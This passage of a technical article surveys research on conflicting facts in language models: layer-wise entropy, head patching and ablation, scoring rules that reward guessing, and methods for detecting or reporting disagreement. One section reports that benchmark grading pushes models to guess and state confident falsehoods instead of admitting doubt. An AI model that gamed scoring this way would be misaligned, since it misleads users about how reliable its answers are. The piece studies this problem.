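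Four models continued training on all 3,000 biographies. Each had a twin that continued from the same starting point without the 1,000 contradictory second biographies.

Each of Cavalli's universities appears in one biography, so a model that matched frequencies would give them equal probability. GPT-2 XL came close to this on average. Across all the people with conflicting biographies, the average probabilities of the first and second answers differed by only 1.7 percentage points. But for individual people, one answer was on average 27 points more probable than the other, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. If the two answers shared all the probability, that would be a split of about 64 to 36.

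To measure uncertainty at each layer, the researchers applied the logit lens and calculated the entropy of the result:

$$H = -\sum_t P(t) \log P(t).$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With logarithms to base 2, an even split between two tokens gives an entropy of 1.

In GPT-2 XL, entropy fell at the same rate in the conflicted model and its twin through the middle layers. From about layer 40, the twin's entropy kept falling towards 0, while the conflicted model's rose towards 1. The other three models showed a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that a model's prediction forms early and the conflict arises only in the final layers.

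### Changing the answer with one layer

The researchers then patched the attention output of one layer at a time, at the last position before the answer. They used only cases where the model had given the answer from the second biography, and counted how often the patch changed its answer to the one from the first.

In ordinary patching, the saved values came from the same model's run on a prompt about a person with no conflicting statements who had attended the desired university. In the twin method, they came from the twin's run on the original prompt, which avoids differences between people. The table shows the share of answers changed by patching the most effective layer.

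| Model | Layers | Invented people, ordinary patching | Invented people, twin method | Real-world facts, twin method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 23.5% | 21.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 72.6% | 61.9% | 42.5% |
| OPT-2.7B | 32 | 64.9% | 66.5% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 62.6% | 58.6% | 27.4% |

In every model, the most effective layer was among the last few. The differences between models are harder to interpret because Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48, so one layer is a much larger fraction of Llama's depth.

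The real-world facts came from DynamicQA, the set of static, changing and disputed questions. The researchers introduced these conflicts too, by continuing the models' training on 2,000 DynamicQA passages, half of them conflicting, instead of looking for conflicts from pretraining. But the models had probably already been trained on text about these subjects, unlike the invented people, and that earlier text could make an answer harder to change. The scoring may also have contributed to the lower rates, because the researchers compared whole names for real-world facts but only the first token for invented people.

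### Attention heads that favour one answer

A layer contains many attention heads, which can support different answers. For each conflict, the researchers therefore picked the 30 heads that added most to the logit of each answer. They either switched off the heads supporting the unwanted answer or amplified those supporting the desired one by a factor of five. The amplification method, JUICE, comes from *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025). The table shows how often the answer changed.

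| Model | Invented people: 30 heads off | Only single-answer heads off | 30 heads amplified | Real-world facts: 30 heads off | 30 heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 64.6% | 66.9% | 96.0% | 43.4% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 84.0% | 91.5% | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 47.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 51.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5% | 81.7% | 83.9% | 33.1% | 48.3% |

Amplification worked best in most cases, but it is weak evidence about how the model normally decides. The researchers chose these heads because the heads raised the logit of "Uk", so making them five times stronger should make "Uk" more likely. It would be useful to test whether the same method could make the model name a university that is in neither of Cavalli's biographies.

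Switching heads off is more informative because it adds no support for the desired answer. It worked better in all four models when the researchers left on the heads that strongly supported both answers, since switching those off also weakens the desired answer. In OPT-2.7B, this left an average of 14 of the model's 1,024 heads to switch off, and doing so changed the answer in nearly every case.

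Heads that supported only one answer were rarer for real-world facts than for invented people, averaging 5 to 11 per conflict compared with 7 to 14. The researchers think this is because real names occur in so many other contexts that fewer heads specialise in one answer. The lower count fits the lower success of most interventions on real-world facts, although switching off the full 30 heads worked slightly better on real-world facts than on invented people in Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-2.7B.

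GPT-2 XL was less exceptional than it appeared in single-layer patching. The twin method's success rose steeply until about 5% of the model's 1,200 heads were patched. In OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B, success levelled off once about 2% of heads were patched.

### The search for a universal circuit

If a model used one mechanism for every conflict, the same heads should matter in most conflicts. To test this, the researchers looked for heads that ranked in the top 30 in at least half of the conflicts, then patched only those heads, using the twin method.

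| Model | Shared heads | Answers changed, invented people | Answers changed, real-world facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5 | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27 | 46.9% | 29.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 14 | 33.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 | 51.5% | 14.2% |

They take these modest rates as evidence against a universal circuit. They favor the explanation that separate circuits retrieve the two answers, and that the prompt determines which circuit is more active. They acknowledge that a more precise search could still find a shared mechanism.

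The results are compatible with many heads being shared across the invented people. When the researchers chose 30 heads separately for each person, the twin method changed 80.5% of Llama-3.2-1B's answers and 92.1% of Qwen3-4B's. The shared heads alone produced more than half of that effect. GPT-2 XL's rate may be low partly because the researchers patched only five heads.

Even if the heads are shared, they may only produce the names of universities and companies rather than handle conflict, because all the invented conflicts concern 25 universities and 32 companies. Patching the heads for people with a single biography would help tell which they do.

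### Late uncertainty and late storage

A model trained on two universities has to end up less certain than its twin, and the logit lens shows only when that difference becomes readable as a choice of next token. Uncertainty that appears at layer 40 therefore doesn't show that layer 40 stores the conflict. Both answers could already be in the state at layer 20 in a form the logit lens can't read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that the tuned lens often finds factual information much earlier than the logit lens does.

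Low entropy in the middle layers also doesn't show which token the reading ranks highest, and that token could be neither of Cavalli's universities. In GPT-2 XL, attention blocks contributed most to the two answers between layers 21 and 47, so the competition may begin well before the entropy curves separate.

Models can also switch answers in their late layers when the training data doesn't conflict. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens to find the layer at which models committed to an answer. Across the models and datasets tested, 97% of the correlations between a wrong answer and later commitment were positive, but 80% were below 0.3. Models therefore tend to commit slightly later when they are wrong, whatever the cause of the error.

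Patching has a similar weakness. By the last few layers, the internal state of a run that is about to produce "Uk" may already contain a nearly finished answer. Copying part of that state into another run can change the output no matter where the conflict began. Such a change shows that late attention can determine the answer, but not that the two facts are stored in the late layers' weights.

Direct answers about Zhang, Li and Wu's invented capitals depended mainly on the middle layers, which is some evidence for storage elsewhere. Their method of undoing the training layer by layer would also work here, by replacing a few layers of a conflicted model with its twin's and seeing which replacement removes the second university. *Where Knowledge Collides* intervened only on attention, so it did not test what the feed-forward blocks contribute.

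How the models learned the conflicts also matters. GPT-2 XL trained on the biographies for 40 passes after pretraining, whereas a pretraining corpus mixes mentions of Canberra with billions of words about other subjects. Such late training can create two answers. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on false facts, such as that Paris is the capital of Germany. For 37.2% of the facts it had known before, the model then gave both the true and the false answer across different prompts. It gave only the false answer for 29.1%, only the true one for 12.2%, and neither for the rest. These figures describe new training that overrides old knowledge, so they could differ for a model trained on both answers throughout pretraining.

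### World capitals with a false answer in the prompt

Researchers have studied context conflicts inside models for longer, and capitals were among their first examples. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired every country with every other country's capital. Each of the 62,992 resulting prompts stated a false capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for that country's capital. The model could answer with the capital it had stored, Warsaw, or the one in the prompt, London.

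Models gave the stored capital more often when the country appeared often in the training data. They were less likely to repeat a false city if that city appeared often. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights, gave stored answers more often, and this tendency appeared first for the most frequent countries.

To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues calculated how much each head $h$ favoured one city over the other:

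$$d_h = \text{logit}_h(\text{Warsaw}) - \text{logit}_h(\text{London}).$$

A head with a consistently positive value is a memory head, and one with a consistently negative value is an in-context head. In Pythia-1.4B, multiplying the output of a single memory head by −0.7 reduced how often the model gave the stored capital from 43% to 4%, and increased how often it gave the prompt's city from 26% to 86%.

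The negative multiplier made the head work against the stored answer, which is a stronger change than switching the head off. Strengthening the head in its normal direction raised the share of stored answers only from 43% to 50%. The head also mostly promoted geographical words, so it wasn't a general detector of truth. On facts from other subjects, the same setting made the model give both the stored answer and the prompt's answer less often, and produce more invalid answers.

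Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used similar prompts to trace how GPT-2 XL produces an answer. The probability of the answer fell when they switched off early feed-forward blocks, and also when they switched off attention in the middle and late layers. They infer that early blocks add information about the country and city, and that later heads bring an answer to the final position. Some of those heads tend to bring the stored answer, and others the one in the prompt.

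Jin and colleagues raised the use of stored answers about capitals from an average of 49.7% to 93.7% across eight models by removing attention heads that favoured the prompt's answer. Removing heads that favoured the stored answer raised the use of the prompt's answer from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing the heads they had chosen using capitals also worked for other questions, but less well. In GPT-2 XL, the use of stored answers rose from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% for questions about countries.

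A model can also give a stored answer because attention heads lower the logit of the competing answer. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave the smallest GPT-2 model 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model repeated the false answer 96% of the time. Two heads counteracted this by attending to "Google" in the prompt and lowering its logit, but they did little to raise the logit of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five, true answers rose from 4% to 50%.

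### Larger models and other prompts

That result depends heavily on the repeated sentence. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in the original models after correcting a fault in the data. Without the false statement, the smallest GPT-2 ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone, true answers rose from 5% to almost 50%, about as much as they had after the change to the two heads.

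Many of the prompts also contained the answer. Over half came from two categories, vehicles and computers, where a product's name often includes its maker, as in "Honda Aviator". Changing the two heads worked well in those categories and much less well in most others.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found that the two answers compete, but found no small group of heads that determines which one the model gives. Switching off the strongest head for the false answer, or boosting the two strongest heads for the true one, raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. The outcome may depend on more heads, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) found that heads specialise by subject, more so in larger models, so averaging over many subjects could also hide a head that matters for geography.

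*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a finding from *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that memory heads and context heads can swap roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports similar layer-by-layer patterns in two somewhat larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. But those conflicts are also in the prompt, and the largest model in *Where Knowledge Collides* has only 4 billion weights.

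### From context conflicts to internal ones

Attention in late layers is important in internal conflicts, as it is in context conflicts. Most of the studies measured heads and layers with the logit lens or a similar method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used independent methods.

The suppression that Ortu and colleagues found depends on attention heads that read the false answer in the prompt, so it doesn't easily extend to a question about Niels Cavalli's university, which contains neither of his universities. Such heads could matter for a prompt like the one about the $1,622 bank balance, which contains one of the mountain's two published heights. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether they do in GPT-4o, because its weights aren't public.

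Strengthening a memory head wouldn't necessarily settle a conflict between two stored answers. In the experiments on capitals, the memory head supported the true answer because the false one came from the prompt. If a model has stored both Canberra and Sydney, the same head might support both. Yu and colleagues didn't test this, because the false city in their prompts was always another country's capital, never Sydney.

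## Why the model states one answer and does not report the disagreement

Suppose a language model completes the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Canberra" a probability of 60% and "Sydney" 40%. If it samples "Sydney", the sentence is the same as it would be if "Sydney" had a probability of 99%, so a reader can't tell how close the choice was. The chosen word also affects what follows. After "Sydney", a remark about the harbour is more probable than a correction, because few documents name a capital and then immediately correct it.

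The model could report the disagreement, for example by giving both heights of Mount Bartle Frere and the year of the new survey. But in pretraining, such a sentence is just another possible continuation. If no document mentions the disagreement, a model that matches the frequencies in its training text won't mention it either. Ye and colleagues would like models to summarise competing views or admit that they don't know, but they don't think pretraining on conflicting text can achieve this.

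### Errors without conflicting documents

A model can make confident errors even when its training documents don't conflict, as with the guesses about Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, derive a minimum error rate for a model trained only on correct documents. Their proof uses the model as a classifier that separates valid statements from false ones.

Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. Half of the classifier's test items are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are random members of $E$. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The model's own error rate then satisfies

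$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{classifier}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the model is from the weak form of calibration that pretraining encourages.

The factor of 2 is easiest to see for a false statement that the classifier accepts. Such a statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model gives it a probability of more than $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much. When the classifier rejects valid statements, the argument relies on the model being calibrated, which means that it produces low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text. If there are few valid statements and many false ones, most of the low-probability statements the model produces must be false.

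The bound suits birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for every right one. If Canberra and Sydney are the only candidates, $|V|/|E|$ is 1 and the bound gives no information. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, notes that models rarely get country capitals wrong.

Conflicting documents also differ from missing facts because the errors they cause would remain even if the model fit its training data perfectly. A model that exactly reproduced an error-free corpus would never state a falsehood, but if the corpus contained false statements, the model would repeat them at the same rate.

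### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit doubt, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the model is right with probability $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - L(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. The table applies this to a model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and answers Canberra.

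| Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Score for "I don't know" | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Any |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 0 | 90% |

(The 2025 paper misprints the cost for the 75% threshold as 2, though its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gives only partial credit. This scoring can rank a less reliable model higher. They report that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. But o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

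This shows that guessing scores higher under the usual rules, but not how much those rules changed any particular model. The reward a model receives during post-training affects it more directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training models to reason with a reward only for correct answers often makes their confidence less accurate and increases wrong answers in other subjects. The researchers therefore have the model state its confidence, and they subtract from its reward the squared difference between that number and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model that is right 60% of the time loses an average of 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.33 if it states 90%, so it gets a higher reward by stating its confidence accurately.

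Neither remedy makes a model report a disagreement. A model that answers "I don't know" gives neither of the mountain's two heights, and one that states a height with "60% confident" still leaves out the other. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, since a model can also hedge, leave out a detail or ask a question.

A confidence threshold also works only if the model's confidence is justified. After the plain prompt about Mount Bartle Frere, GPT-4o assigned the newer height a probability of 99.3%, so answering would raise its expected score unless the penalty for an error was more than about 142 points. A model that is 80% confident in a popular myth would pass the 75% threshold and repeat the myth.

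### Tests with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can decide whether to guess. In the *Nature* version, they tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often when the rule gave more credit for abstaining. But under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer, all four had negative scores, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

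Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found even less adjustment. They gave ten models questions with stated penalties of up to 100 points, and the models almost never abstained. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they also calculated what each model would have scored if it had abstained whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold. At penalties of 10 or more, abstaining this way would have raised every model's score. GPT-5-mini's score would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

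The paper concludes that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. The results on this exam support only part of that conclusion. The models' stated confidence was typically 47 to 85 percentage points away from their actual accuracy. Even the improved scores were all below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. Much of the improvement could therefore come from answering less often, since a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer already makes answering worthwhile only above 91% confidence.

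*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), however, found that GPT-4o's confidence predicted whether it would abstain when given the option. The study estimated confidence from the model's output probabilities instead of asking for a number. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, although nobody had told it to use a threshold. The two studies are compatible if a model has a habitual threshold but doesn't adjust it to the stakes. They also used different models and measures of confidence.

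One objection to the proposal is that people who ask about a mountain don't say how many points they would deduct for an error. Kalai and colleagues concede this and note that ordinary questions are a more realistic test. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't.

### Refusal and familiar names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a group of features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that promote declining to answer and are active by default when a user asks a question. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress this default group. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the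 model made up an answer about Batkin.

This mechanism can explain some errors about missing facts. For example, the model recognised the name of the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy and credited him with a paper he didn't write. But the mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar, not to whether the stored answers agree. Australia is familiar whether a model has stored one capital for it or two, so the default refusal would switch off in both cases. The study didn't test facts with two stored answers, and other parts of the network could respond to a conflict.

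### Asking the same question again

If the model won't mention a disagreement, someone can look for it by asking several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers and group those with the same meaning. They then compute

$$H = -\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$. In the simplest version, this is the share of the sampled answers with that meaning. If all the answers agree, the semantic entropy is zero. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

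Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, where guessing would give 0.5. Entropy that counted each wording as a separate answer reached 0.69. Semantic entropy suits cases like Kalai's birthday, where a model lacks the fact and guesses differently each time.

It can easily miss a stored conflict. GPT-4o gave the newer height of Mount Bartle Frere in 494 of 500 answers and the older one in six, so the entropy was

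$$-(0.988 \ln 0.988 + 0.012 \ln 0.012) \approx 0.07.$$

That is close to zero, and a practical check would use far fewer than 500 samples. If it used ten, all the answers would agree about 89% of the time, and the measured entropy would then be exactly zero. After the sentence about a bank balance of $1,622, the probabilities were 32.1% and 67.9%, for an entropy of 0.63. The weights were the same in both cases, but the conflict was visible with only one of the prompts. In DynamicQA, too, semantic entropy poorly indicated which facts had changed.

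The *Nature* version by Kalai and colleagues includes a check that takes less compute. The model answers twice, then checks whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first; otherwise it abstains. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty, so rounding could shift them by a point.

| Model on SimpleQA | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check | Right, one answer | Right, with check |
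|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, which had already abstained on about a third of the questions. It also removed some right answers, so a developer who cares only about accuracy has a reason not to use it. The remaining errors include wrong answers that the model gave twice and any mistakes in judging consistency. The figures don't show how many of these errors came from conflicting documents.

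For a stored conflict, the check can increase the share of wrong answers among those it lets through if the model gives the false answer more often than the true one. After the bank balance, two independent answers from GPT-4o would both be the old height 46% of the time, both be the new one 10% of the time, and differ 44% of the time, in which case the check would abstain. Of the answers it let through, 82% would be wrong, compared with 68% without the check. Requiring two answers to agree squares the odds of the old height against the new one, just as halving the temperature does.

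### Changing the wording

Another approach is to ask the question in several different ways. If $P_k$ is the distribution of answers to wording $k$ and $\bar P$ is the average over $m$ wordings, the entropy of the pooled answers splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar P) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} H(P_k) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} D(P_k \,\|\, \bar P).$$

The first sum is the average disagreement among answers to the same wording. The second, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the additional disagreement between wordings. For the two prompts about the mountain, the pooled entropy is 0.64, of which 0.35 comes from the first sum and 0.30 from the second (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Under greedy decoding, repeating either prompt would give the same answer every time, so only comparing the answers to the two prompts would reveal the conflict.

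The choice of wordings matters a lot. Asking for the mountain's "height" and then its "elevation" might produce 1,611 m both times. Asking for a table of Australian states and their highest points changes much more of the context, and it led Gemini 1.5 Pro to give the old height. Prompts that contain a candidate answer, like the one with the bank balance, are riskier because the model may copy that answer. The answer can also change because the model doesn't know the fact and is guessing.

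Repeating or rewording a question does not reveal an error when the model gives the same false answer every time, as with GPT-3's claim about a goldfish's memory. Both sums in the formula are then zero, as they are for a fact the model always gets right. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not detect such errors, which include common misconceptions learned from training data. Finding these errors requires evidence from outside the model, such as a survey record or a reliable document.

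### Reports based on conflicting documents

Outside evidence puts the disagreement in the prompt, where the model can compare the documents directly. Ye and colleagues suggest that these conflicts may be easier to handle than conflicts in the weights, because models can already identify contradictions in a text and summarise different views. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this.

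ConflictScore splits a response into individual claims and has a language model compare each claim with every document. A claim has conflicting evidence if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. A document that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it, so a sentence that covers both sides may not count as a conflict. The main score is the share of claims with conflicting evidence, so lower is better. On 2,293 test items, the method was 93% accurate at detecting whether a conflict was present.

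The researchers then gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. One version of the prompt didn't mention disagreement. Another asked the model to be cautious and consider all perspectives, and the most detailed told it to attribute information and point out conflicts.

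| Share of claims with conflicting evidence | Plain prompt | Request for balance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

About half of the claims took one side of a question on which the documents disagreed, and instructions hardly changed this. But the score can underrate a balanced report. If one sentence attributes a view to one source and the next attributes the opposite view to another, the method can count both sentences as one-sided. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and think it may explain why the detailed rules didn't help more.

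The models also tended to take the better-supported side. A second score measures the share of relevant documents that contradict each claim. Together, the two scores imply that with the plain prompt, on average at most about 32% of the relevant documents contradicted a claim with conflicting evidence. Many of these claims may therefore be reasonable summaries of the majority view that leave out the minority view. A reader looking for Mount Bartle Frere's old height would still not find it in such a summary.

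### Whether search and reasoning help

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models can use a warning about a conflict. They gave four models questions from TruthfulQA, each with two possible answers and ten documents from Google Search. Each model answered, used ConflictScore to check its response against the documents, and then answered again using the results.

| Model | Search results only | With instructions to weigh evidence | After conflict feedback |
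|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

Where the method found a conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used the feedback to correct 37 of its 50 wrong answers, but changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt, which the comparison with written instructions doesn't appear to control for. The experiment also had no test without search results, so it doesn't show how much search helped.

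Search results can reintroduce a popular error, as they did in one of the spoiled answers. The model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. Several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing it was also illegal, and after the feedback the model changed its answer to match them. ConflictScore gives every document equal weight. When the researchers had gpt-oss-20b assess the documents' trustworthiness first, its accuracy rose only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

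Searching could settle the mountain's height if the model finds the 2016 survey record, but not if it finds only Queensland's tourism page. Searching also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds no clear answer, and they add in OpenAI's summary of their work that some questions have no available answer.

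Reasoning before answering can bring both stored answers into the text. OpenAI's o1 mentioned both heights while reasoning, but it then gave the outdated one as its answer. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, reasoning reduced the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy from 74 to 47 percentage points, and its confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But under high penalties, its decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 12% of the time with reasoning, compared with 18% without.
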